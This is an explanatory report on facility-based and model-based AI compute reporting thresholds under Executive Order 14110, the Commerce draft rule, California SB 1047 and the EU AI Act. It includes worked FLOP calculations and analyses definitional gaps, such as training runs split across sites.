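# Facility-based and model-based compute reporting thresholds, and training runs split across sites

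## Compute, capacity and what a reporting threshold does

A compute reporting threshold requires someone to tell a government about AI work once the computing resources ("compute") behind it exceed a set amount. There are two kinds. A facility-based threshold applies when the computing power of one cluster, a set of machines networked so they can work on one job, exceeds a set level. A model-based threshold applies when the total computation used to train one model does.

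For a time, the United States had both facility-based and model-based thresholds. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set one for models and another for clusters (Federal Register, 2023). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists that order as revoked and the EU AI Act's model-based threshold as in force.

Proposals to govern AI through compute often assume that training the most advanced models takes large clusters that outsiders can detect. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines that assumption. A developer might instead train one model on hardware at two or more sites, which is called a split run. The question is which kind of threshold a split run escapes, and it can escape in two ways. It may fall outside the rule's definition, so that the developer owes no report, and the rule then needs new wording. Or it may fall inside the definition while only the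 developer can tell that it does. In that case someone else needs access to the relevant figures, which new wording alone will not provide.

### Amounts and rates

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast hardware can compute.

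Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, while a cluster's capacity is the number of operations it can perform per second. A slow cluster can reach any total if it runs long enough, just as a slow car can cover any distance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with a single Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations (FLOP) in a week, or 604,800 seconds.

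That sum assumes that the chip runs at its top rate all week. In practice it runs more slowly, because data takes time to move through its memory and some calculations have to wait for the results of others. Peak capacity is the highest rate that a set of chips could reach in theory, and utilisation is the share of that capacity that a training run achieves. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, put utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. At 40% utilisation, the A100 would perform about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in its week.

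Peak capacity also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Erben and colleagues put the peak of Nvidia's H100, a later chip, at close to 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit numbers typically double the rate. A rule about peak capacity therefore has to specify the number format.

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, puts these quantities together in one formula:

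C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in use in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, for ten days (864,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation. The total compute is 1,000 × 864,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Running 100 chips for 100 days at the same utilisation gives the same total, but peak capacity falls from 10^18 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A capacity threshold may therefore apply only to the first run, even though a threshold on total compute would treat both the same.

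If the number of chips changes during training, the Commission's method applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the chips are of different types, H becomes a weighted average. The formula has no term for location, so chips count towards N in the same way whether they are in one building or two.

The same formula gives the length of a training run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and Erben and colleagues put the main phase of that training at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At an assumed 40% utilisation, this would take about 67 days, which fits the two to four months they give as usual for leading models. The formula also connects the two thresholds in the US order, 10^20 operations per second for a cluster and 10^26 operations for a model. A cluster exactly at its threshold would take about 11.5 days at full peak capacity to perform 10^26 operations, or about 29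 days at 40% utilisation.

Developers can also estimate total training compute from the size of the model and its training data, instead of from the hardware. For many language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). In one of the Commission's examples, 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers can use each method as a loose check on the other. In the 23 pairs of estimates that Erben and colleagues compared, the methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

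### Why the chips must exchange updates

One H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 3,000 years to do the computation behind Llama 3.1 405B, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to improve its performance on the training data. In a common arrangement, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and works through its own share of the data. Each group calculates slightly different adjustments, so at the end of every step the groups average them and apply the result, which makes the copies identical again. Without this exchange, the copies would drift apart and the developer would have many poorly trained models. At two bytes each, 405 billion parameters fill 810 gigabytes, while the H100 in the Commission's examples has 80 gigabytes of memory. The developer therefore has to divide each copy among many chips, which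 must also pass intermediate results to one another within every step.

All of this requires fast links, which are easier to provide inside one building than between cities. This is a large part of why developers prefer to concentrate their hardware, and why advanced models are trained in data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). In low-communication training, sites work alone for many steps between exchanges of updates, so slower links between them matter less.

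### The parts of a reporting threshold

Anyone who drafts a reporting threshold has to decide what it measures, at what level it applies, who must report, when, and what the report contains. Heim and Koessler add two questions to answer first: which risks the rule should counter, and which models could pose them. The US order is a useful example because it contained both a facility-based and a model-based threshold.

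| Part | Model-based threshold in the US order | Facility-based threshold in the US order |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Operations used to train one model | Theoretical maximum operations per second of one cluster |
| Level | More than 10^26, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10^20 per second |
| Who reports | Companies that develop, or show an intent to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models" (the order's term for powerful general models with possible security risks) | Companies, individuals and other organisations that acquire, develop or possess a potential large-scale cluster |
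| When | On an ongoing basis, planned training included | On any acquisition, development or possession |
| What the report contains | Training activities and their security, who holds the model's parameters and how they protect them, results of adversarial safety tests | Existence and location of the cluster, total computing power |

Much of the difficulty is in defining "one model" and "one cluster". In the order, "cluster" meant machines in a single data centre connected by a fast network, but other drafters have defined it differently.

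The duties can also fall on different people. If a developer rents its hardware, the developer must report the model, while the company that owns the machines must report the cluster. Heim and Koessler point out that merely possessing the infrastructure triggers this second kind of threshold, whether the machines are used to train models or only to run them for customers.

A cluster's owner knows its peak capacity from the day of installation, but a model's total compute is final only when training ends, so a rule that requires earlier notice has to rely on forecasts. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*), and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting it or learning that the model will meet it. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer knows whether a model will meet the threshold one to three weeks before the main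 training phase begins, reasoning that nobody commits that much money without a plan. They acknowledge that there is little public information about this.

They recommend that the notification give the training duration, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic design of the model. A regulator could recalculate the training compute from the first three, but could not tell from the notification alone whether the figures were true.

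A reporting threshold can also trigger other duties. Providers of models above the EU threshold must evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

### Why regulators chose compute, and what weakens it

Regulators care about risk, or at least dangerous capability, and both are hard to measure before a model exists. Compute is much easier to measure, because a developer can estimate it before training and calculate it before release, from hardware records or from the model's design. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this as the main reason laws use compute, since it lets regulators identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, if imperfectly.

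A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, because training runs that large are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips to train a model costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, using a 2024 rental price that they call rather optimistic. In principle, outsiders can also check compute without learning trade secrets. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that companies that rent out computing power could probably work out how much computation a customer's job has used from the billing records and basic technical data they already hold.

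Compute thresholds rely on a link between compute and capability. That link comes from scaling laws, the observed regularity that models trained with more compute make smaller errors on their training task, such as predicting the next word. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each of these relationships is approximate, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use a threshold only as a first filter, then base the developer's required precautions on tests of the model itself. EU law on online platforms works somewhat like this. A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU counts as very large and must then assess the risks it creates.

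The main weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that better methods need less compute, so the models just below it become more capable over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. Erben and colleagues cite a school mathematics test on which strong performance once took a model of about 34 billion parameters. Researchers raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on that test from 45% to 68% with about 2% of its original training compute, though smaller models still seem to lack the range of larger ones. Ansari adds that capability increasingly comes from computation after training, for instance when a model works through a problem at length before answering, and training thresholds do not count that computation.

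Sara Hooker, an AI researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that the drift is gradual, that regulators can adjust the threshold, and that a company that cuts compute without better methods gets a weaker model. Hooker's objection seems strongest against a threshold that determines what a developer must do about a model. It has less force against one that only triggers a report, because a false alarm then leads only to some paperwork. Missing a dangerous model that falls below the threshold is a real loss in either case.

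Adjusting the threshold is hard because there are arguments for both lowering and raising it. More efficient methods are a reason to lower it. Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommended raising the EU threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, because the present one would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Article 51 directs the European Commission to amend the thresholds as technology develops. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

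Whatever the reporting threshold, better methods lower the compute a training run needs, whether it uses one site or several. Splitting a run is a different problem because the developer can do the same amount of computation in different places.

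## Facility-based thresholds: what counts as one computing cluster

Whether a facility-based threshold covers hardware in different places depends on what the rule counts as one cluster. Executive Order 14110 addresses this in Section 4.2(b)(ii), and a later federal draft and a Californian bill both reused most of that section's wording.

The order, as published in the Federal Register, set three conditions for a reportable cluster: its machines had to be in one data centre, be connected by links above a certain speed, and have a combined peak capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The order's separate rule on foreign cloud customers used the same conditions. The Secretary of Commerce had to consult the State, Defense and Energy secretaries and the Director of National Intelligence, then define the technical conditions and keep them up to date. The figures in the order applied until the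 Secretary defined those conditions.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and computing power, but not its users, purpose or network layout. The government could learn from such a report where a very large training run might take place, but not whether one was under way.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

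The definition starts from "a set of machines". The order defines 33 terms, but not "machine", "datacenter" or "computing cluster". Read strictly, it required the owner to report a computing cluster that "has" a qualifying set of machines, so a network spanning several cities would qualify if the machines at any one site met all the conditions on their own.

The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter". This is the only phrase in the definition that plainly concerns place, and it prevents anyone from adding together the capacity of separate sites. A company with 10^20 operations per second split equally between two cities had no cluster to report, however fast the link between them.

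The next phrase is "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" (100 billion bits per second). "Transitively" means an indirect path is enough. If machine A has a fast link to machine B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same set even without a cable between them. A definition of a large cluster needs something like this because no machine in a large cluster is directly linked to all the others.

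It also makes the definition broad. Suppose two halls of one data centre hold 50,000 chips each and a single 200 Gbit/s cable joins them. All 100,000 chips then belong to one set, although conventional training across the two halls would need far more than one such cable. If the definition didn't require the chips to be in a single data centre, chips in buildings hundreds of kilometres apart could also count as one set.

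The threshold applied to a cluster's "theoretical maximum" capacity, so an owner could not get below it by running the chips slowly or leaving half of them idle. This makes the rule easy to apply, since anyone who knows the number and type of chips can calculate the capacity without usage records.

The definition ends with "for training AI", which can mean two things. The words may describe how to measure capacity, so that the owner uses the chip's rate for the kind of arithmetic that training involves. Or they may limit the rule to clusters whose purpose is training, which would exclude clusters that only serve users.

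### How many chips make 10^20 operations per second

The order counts "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying how many bits each number has, although a chip's peak rate depends on the number of bits. The H100's peak rate is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers.

Nvidia also advertises a rate "with sparsity" that is higher than the ordinary, or dense, rate. If half the numbers in a model are zeros in a fixed pattern, the chip can skip them, which doubles its nominal speed. Developers seldom train large models this way, but a "theoretical maximum" could arguably include the speedup.

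The table shows how many chips are needed to reach 10^20 operations per second under each way of counting. The newer chip is the Blackwell Ultra, which Nvidia began shipping in its GB300 systems in 2025. It performs about 2.5 × 10^15 dense 16-bit operations per second and also supports 4-bit numbers.

| Way of counting | H100s needed | Blackwell Ultra chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 101,000 | 40,000 |
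| 8-bit, dense | 50,500 | 20,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 25,300 | 10,000 |
| 4-bit, dense | No 4-bit mode | 6,700 |

An owner with 60,000 H100s could therefore be well below the threshold or well above it. The range is wider for the newer chip, because reaching the threshold takes a sixth as many chips at dense 4-bit as at dense 16-bit. Scientific supercomputing usually uses 64-bit numbers. An H100 performs only about 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second on those, so it would take about 1.5 million H100s to reach the threshold. The phrase "for training AI" is a reason not to use the 64-bit figure, because developers do not train large models with 64-bit numbers. Developers do use both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, so the phrase doesn't settle which of those to count.

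The order also leaves unclear what counts as one operation. Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. Chip makers count this as two operations, and the figures above follow that convention, but the order doesn't specify how to count it. Counting it as one would double the number of chips needed to reach the threshold. The order's definition of an operation also includes any "assignment" involving floating-point numbers. This would normally mean storing a value, which chip makers don't count in their peak rates.

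A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as chips improve, because clusters need fewer chips to reach it. In dense 16-bit performance, 40,000 Blackwell Ultra chips match 101,000 H100s. A threshold on training compute instead becomes less strict over time, because better methods let developers train capable models using less compute than the threshold.

### How the cluster level relates to the model level

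The order's two thresholds loosely match, since a cluster at the facility threshold could train a reportable model in about 29 days at 40% utilisation.

A smaller cluster could do the same by running for longer. With 40,000 H100s in one building, a developer would need about 73 days at 40% utilisation to reach 10^26 operations, which is within the usual two to four months for leading models. The developer would have to report the model, but nobody would have to report the cluster, because on the dense 16-bit count it has only about 40% of the capacity that triggers a report.

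Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s with a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, a sixth of the cluster threshold. But the training used nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The number format affects this comparison too. If the owner counts 8-bit operations with sparsity, 25,300 H100s are enough to require a report. If the developer then trains with 16-bit numbers at 40% of the dense rate, those chips take about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations, instead of 29. A drafter who wants the two thresholds to match has to choose the number format first.

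### Hard cases

Large developers often put several buildings on one campus. Suppose two neighbouring buildings, connected by fast fibre, hold 60,000 H100s each. Each building has a capacity of about 5.9 × 10^19 dense 16-bit operations per second, and together they have about 1.2 × 10^20. The developer has to report the cluster if "a single datacenter" means the campus, but not if it means one building.

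The campus reading fits the apparent purpose better, because the fast links let all the machines work on one job. But the developer could reasonably argue from the word "single" that each building counts separately, and the Secretary of Commerce would have had to decide. The choice of reading doesn't matter under the 8-bit count, because each building exceeds the threshold alone.

When companies share a building, a network link between them can put their machines over the threshold. Suppose two companies each keep 60,000 H100s in the same rented building. If their networks are separate, each company has its own set of machines, and both sets are below the threshold on the dense 16-bit count. If a link of more than 100 Gbit/s joins the networks, the 120,000 chips form one set, which is above the threshold.

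Even then, it is unclear who has to report. The duty falls on whoever possesses the cluster, but each company possesses only half of it, and the landlord owns the building but none of the machines. The order has no rule for adding up the holdings of different owners, so both companies could plausibly decline to report. Their case for not reporting would be weaker if they were subsidiaries of one parent, which could be said to possess both halves.

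A third case is a cluster that runs finished models for users but does no training. The owner can leave it out of the reports if "for training AI" describes the cluster's purpose, but has to include it if the phrase describes how to measure capacity.

Including a cluster used for serving models seems the better reading. The phrase about training directly follows the number of operations per second, and the duty arises from possession, with no mention of use. In practice, an owner may be able to switch the same chips from serving to training without buying anything. A purpose test would also force the government to rely on the owner's account of what the machines are doing.

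The owner of a half-built cluster probably had to report it before the last chips arrived. Suppose an owner plans to install 110,000 H100s and has 40,000 running. The installed chips fall short of the required capacity, so on a strict reading of the technical conditions there is nothing to report yet. But the duty also covered anyone who "develops" a "potential" cluster, and those words make little sense unless they include unfinished projects. The order did not specify how long before completion the owner had to report, or whether a plan without any hardware was enough.

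### The Commerce Department's draft rule

Commerce first collected this information through a mandatory survey issued on 26 January 2024. It sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, powerful models, so a company that owned a large cluster but developed no such models might not have received it.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft of the planned permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September and gave the public a month to comment. The Bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information about industries that support national defence. One stated aim was to find out how many US companies had the hardware to develop powerful models.

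The draft changed the cluster definition in several ways:

- It left out the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre.
- It raised the network speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s.
- It excluded sparsity from the capacity calculation.
- It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

The last two changes closed gaps in the order. For the H100, they ruled out 25,300 chips and any doubling of the other figures. But the draft still did not specify a number format, so both 101,000 and 50,500 chips remained defensible. For the Blackwell Ultra, the possible counts still ranged from 6,700 to 40,000 chips.

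The draft's higher network speed threshold narrows the definition of a cluster. Common speeds for network equipment include 100, 200 and 400 Gbit/s. Links of 200 Gbit/s would have joined machines into one cluster under the order, but not under the draft.

Dropping the single-data-centre requirement could matter far more, yet the Bureau gave no reason for it. It may have wanted to cover clusters that span several sites, or only to shorten the sentence. The draft's wording adds to the doubt, because the preamble's invitation to comment refers to "networking" of over 300 Gbit/s, while the rule itself says "data center networking".

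Under the preamble's wording, a sufficiently fast fibre link between two cities would make two sites one cluster. Under the rule's wording, the answer depends on whether "data center networking" means a type of equipment or the network inside a data centre. A long link built from such equipment might count under the first reading, while the second would keep a weaker form of the old restriction. A rule's text normally prevails over its preamble, so the owner of two linked sites would have had good grounds for treating them separately.

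The draft would also require companies to email the Bureau every quarter about any reportable activity planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have to cover plans up to 15 October. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

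Unfinished clusters were covered because "developing" a cluster was a reportable activity. An owner who intended to start construction in August would have to report it in April, perhaps years before the chips could do any work. It is less clear whether existing clusters were covered. The order covered anyone who "possessed" a cluster, whereas the draft rule covered "coming into possession" of one, so a company that had already finished its cluster and planned no changes could argue that it had nothing to report. However, the preamble refers to companies that "have developed" clusters, which suggests that existing clusters were covered too.

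It is also uncertain how much the Bureau would have learned about each cluster. The draft required the Bureau's questions to address the training and security of models, who holds their parameters, the results of safety tests, and other matters of safety or national security. Little of this would have applied to an owner who developed no models. The list did not mention a cluster's location or capacity, which the order required owners to report, though the Bureau was free to ask about them.

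The draft covered a broader group. It applied to any individual in the United States and to companies formed under US law, including their foreign branches. So a US company would apparently have had to report a cluster that one of its branches owned abroad. A subsidiary formed under foreign law would apparently not have been covered, even if it operated in the United States, because the draft considered location only for individuals.

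The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies then exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It put the total burden on new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 companies. The range of zero to 15 is surprisingly vague given that the department had already surveyed the industry, though its duty to keep the answers confidential may be part of the reason.

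### California's definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047*, an AI safety bill passed in August 2024, also did not require a cluster's machines to be in a single data centre. It defined a computing cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second", with a peak capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version, contains the same definition, so the omission was not a late amendment.

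In the bill, as in the federal draft, only the phrase "data center networking" suggested that the machines might have to be in one place. The bill was clearer that a cluster serving users could count, because its definition included clusters that "can be used for training artificial intelligence", whatever their current use.

The bill also covered shared ownership more broadly than the order did, because it defined a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. Two companies that jointly ran a cluster might therefore have counted as one operator, whereas under the order each could argue that it possessed only half of the cluster.

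Despite this definition, the bill contained no facility-based reporting threshold, so operators did not have to tell the state that a cluster existed. Their duties began when a customer used enough computing resources to train a "covered model", which at first meant one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Operators then had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut the work down promptly. They also had to keep records for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request.

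The bill used a rate of computing to decide which operators had duties and an amount of computing to decide which customers they had to check. A company that trained its own model on its own cluster had no customer to check, though it would have had separate duties as the model's developer.

| | Executive Order 14110 | Commerce draft | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A single data centre | No condition | No condition |
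| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s |
| Peak capacity per second | 10^20 | More than 10^20 | At least 10^20 |
| Number format | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sparsity | Not specified | Excluded | Not specified |
| Connection with training | Capacity "for training AI" | Capacity "for AI training" | "Can be used for training" |
| Main duty | Report existence, location and computing power | Send quarterly notices and answer questions | Check customers and keep records |

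### What is in force in late 2026

None of these three definitions appears to be in force. California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047 on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (The White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). A later order directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of promoting American dominance in AI.

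The fate of the Commerce draft is less clear. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows the draft still on the agency's agenda under "Final Rule Stage" in September 2025, nearly eight months after the order was revoked. An agenda can include rules that an agency has stopped working on but not yet removed, so the entry is weak evidence that Commerce intended to finish this one.

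By July 2026 the Bureau's AI plans concerned exports, according to MLex's *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026). *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the Commerce Department's 2026 agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not list the reporting rule as pending, completed or withdrawn. But the summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission does not prove that Commerce has dropped the draft.

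The United States probably has no facility-based compute report in force and no active plan for one. A later administration could revive the idea without a new law if the Defense Production Act still allowed it to collect the information. The draft would need some rewriting because it cites the revoked order as part of its legal basis.

The most similar recent proposal was a draft export rule in early 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, it would have tied licences for AI chips to planned computing capacity, and it treated shipments of up to 1,000 GB300 chips as relatively modest. Measured by dense 16-bit performance, 1,000 of these chips have about a fortieth of the 2023 order's threshold capacity. The draft rule covered only exports and would not have required owners to report domestic clusters. Commerce withdrew it in March, according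 to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

It is harder to determine what facility rules apply outside the United States. The EU's compute threshold applies to models, not clusters. Researchers have proposed much stricter facility rules, including requiring registration of clusters with more than 16 advanced chips, but these proposals aren't binding unless a government adopts them.

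## Model-based thresholds: what counts as one model's training compute

Which models a model-based threshold covers depends on which operations count toward a model's total compute, and on where one model ends and the next begins. The EU has the most detailed rules on both points, because the European Commission published an annex on counting in July 2025. The American and Korean laws are much less specific.

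### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

Article 51 of the EU AI Act creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to it if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. That is difficult to judge, so the Article adds a presumption that a model has such capabilities if the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

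The responsible company is the "provider", which develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the provider and rule out arguments based on safeguards, because a risk that needs safeguards still exists. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

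The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer that stays below that threshold therefore avoids the presumption and the automatic duty to notify, but its model may still be included in the class.

Because the Act counts "cumulative" compute, a developer cannot treat each phase of training as a separate amount. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the total includes compute used for all activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training (the long first phase on a broad dataset), fine-tuning (shorter, more specialised training afterwards) and generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces).

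The guidelines go further than the recital by treating everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run, even after release, as work on the same model. Suppose a provider releases a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later trains it with another 3 × 10^24. In the Commission's view, the provider now has one model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and must notify. The provider could answer that the recital covers only computation before deployment. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU Court of Justice would make the final decision, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

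### When a developer "knows"

The two-week notification period in Article 52 can start before training ends. According to Recital 112, developers allocate computing resources well in advance, so they can know early that a model will meet the threshold. Under the guidelines, a provider should therefore estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking compute throughout the model's development.

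This doesn't guarantee notice before training. A provider that finishes its estimate the day before the run starts can notify the Commission nearly two weeks into it. That is a fifth of the way through a run of about 67 days, the length estimated earlier for Llama 3.1 405B.

Erben and colleagues looked at what a developer knows at each stage.

| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
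| Planning infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | Rough model size, maximum compute available |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, rough amount of training data |
| Small trial runs | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested settings, better compute estimates |
| Committing resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration |
| Starting training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
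| Finishing training | Typically 2 to 6 months later | Final total |

The study recommends notification when the developer commits its resources, because the compute estimate is then reliable and most of the money is still unspent. But it is inconsistent about when this happens. Its table gives days to two weeks before training, while its summary gives one to three weeks in one place and three to four in another. The study relied partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies, so the commitment itself is probably a better guide than any of these timings.

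If a developer updates a model continuously, compute builds up without a clear start or finish. Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer give notice when it commits to a training plan that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. They would also require notice when another company takes over a model to train it further, once the original and planned compute together are reasonably certain to exceed the threshold.

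They suggest that a notice "potentially" include the networking specification if the training is geographically distributed, along with the hardware, utilisation and duration details mentioned earlier. A regulator could use this to judge whether the expected utilisation was plausible for sites that far apart. The regulator would also learn that the run was split.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* call mainly for the estimated total training compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it. They don't list sites or networks among the required contents of the notice, so a provider can apparently report a split run without mentioning that it is split. Under the guidelines, providers send the notice through EU SEND, a confidential document platform.

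### What goes into the total

Under the guidelines' general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission's formula adds up compute across chips and periods of use, and has no term for location. The annex also covers activities that are borderline cases of training.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| All computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
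| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training behind any weights (parameters) that the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Training a parent model whose outputs teach this one |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers during training |
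| | Research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed the other 90 to find those ten. It doesn't count the compute for a batch generated in a failed experiment if it uses none of that batch.

Generating data can take far more compute than learning from it. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Language models that learn by attempting problems and receiving scores for their answers raise the same issue. Developers can generate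 the attempts on different machines from those that update the model, but under the guidelines the compute used for the attempts still counts.

Erben and colleagues would have counted less compute. They favoured leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, though they acknowledged that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation. They also proposed that developers need not track minor activities in detail if these made up less than 20% of the total, an exemption the Commission does not have.

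Operations count equally in all number formats, so an operation on 8-bit numbers adds as much to the total as one on 16-bit numbers. A run that uses 8-bit numbers can reach the threshold sooner because chips perform those operations faster.

Article 51 counts floating-point operations, whereas the US order counted "integer or floating-point" ones. A developer that trained partly with integer or one-bit arithmetic could argue that those operations fall outside the EU total. Erben and colleagues suggest that one such design, BitNet, might cut the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token to as little as 0.16. They calculated that figure by dividing six by a ratio of energy use rather than of operation counts, so it is weak evidence for how far the total would fall.

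Providers can use any estimation method that they believe is accurate to within 30%. If a provider's best estimate is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate would be acceptable even if the true total were as high as 1.04 × 10^25. The margin covers honest uncertainty, and nothing in the guidelines lets a provider subtract 30% from a total it knows is above the threshold.

The choice of method can also determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer's hardware records give 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while the calculation from model size and training data gives 8.6 × 10^24. These differ by a factor of about 1.4, the average gap that Erben and colleagues found. They proposed that developers report both figures and compare the geometric mean with the threshold. Here the mean would be 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The Commission requires only one method, so this developer might reasonably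 choose the one that puts its model below the threshold.

### Modified models and the one-third rule

Developers often build on one another's models, especially those with downloadable weights. If the original provider trains its own model further, or pays someone to do so, the guidelines treat the result as the same model. An independent company that trains the model further becomes the provider of a modified model only if the training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

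Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company that modifies it using 9 × 10^24 FLOP stays under a third of that amount and has no duties as a provider. A company that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider, and because the original was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is presumed to be in it too. The company must then notify the Commission.

The Commission uses a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. But a fraction allows very large modifications of very large models to go unreported. If the original took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, another company could use 9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, nine times the EU level, and still be under a third of the original compute.

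A third probably does not mark the point where capabilities change significantly. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main phase. This later training greatly improved the model's reasoning and used about a quarter as much compute as the main phase. An independent company making the same improvement to someone else's model would not have met the Commission's test. The company could still count as a provider if the Commission relied on the underlying standard of significant change, but it would have little reason to declare itself one.

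### One model, several companies in turn

The one-third rule leaves a gap when companies train a model in stages. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it. Company B, acting independently, trains it with another 2 × 10^24. The model has now been trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but apparently nobody has to report it. A's total is below the threshold, and B added only 22% of A's compute, less than the one-third that would make B a provider.

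If B adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP instead, it passes the one-third threshold and becomes a provider. It must then include the compute used to produce the weights it inherited, which brings the total to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. B has to notify the Commission even though A used most of that compute.

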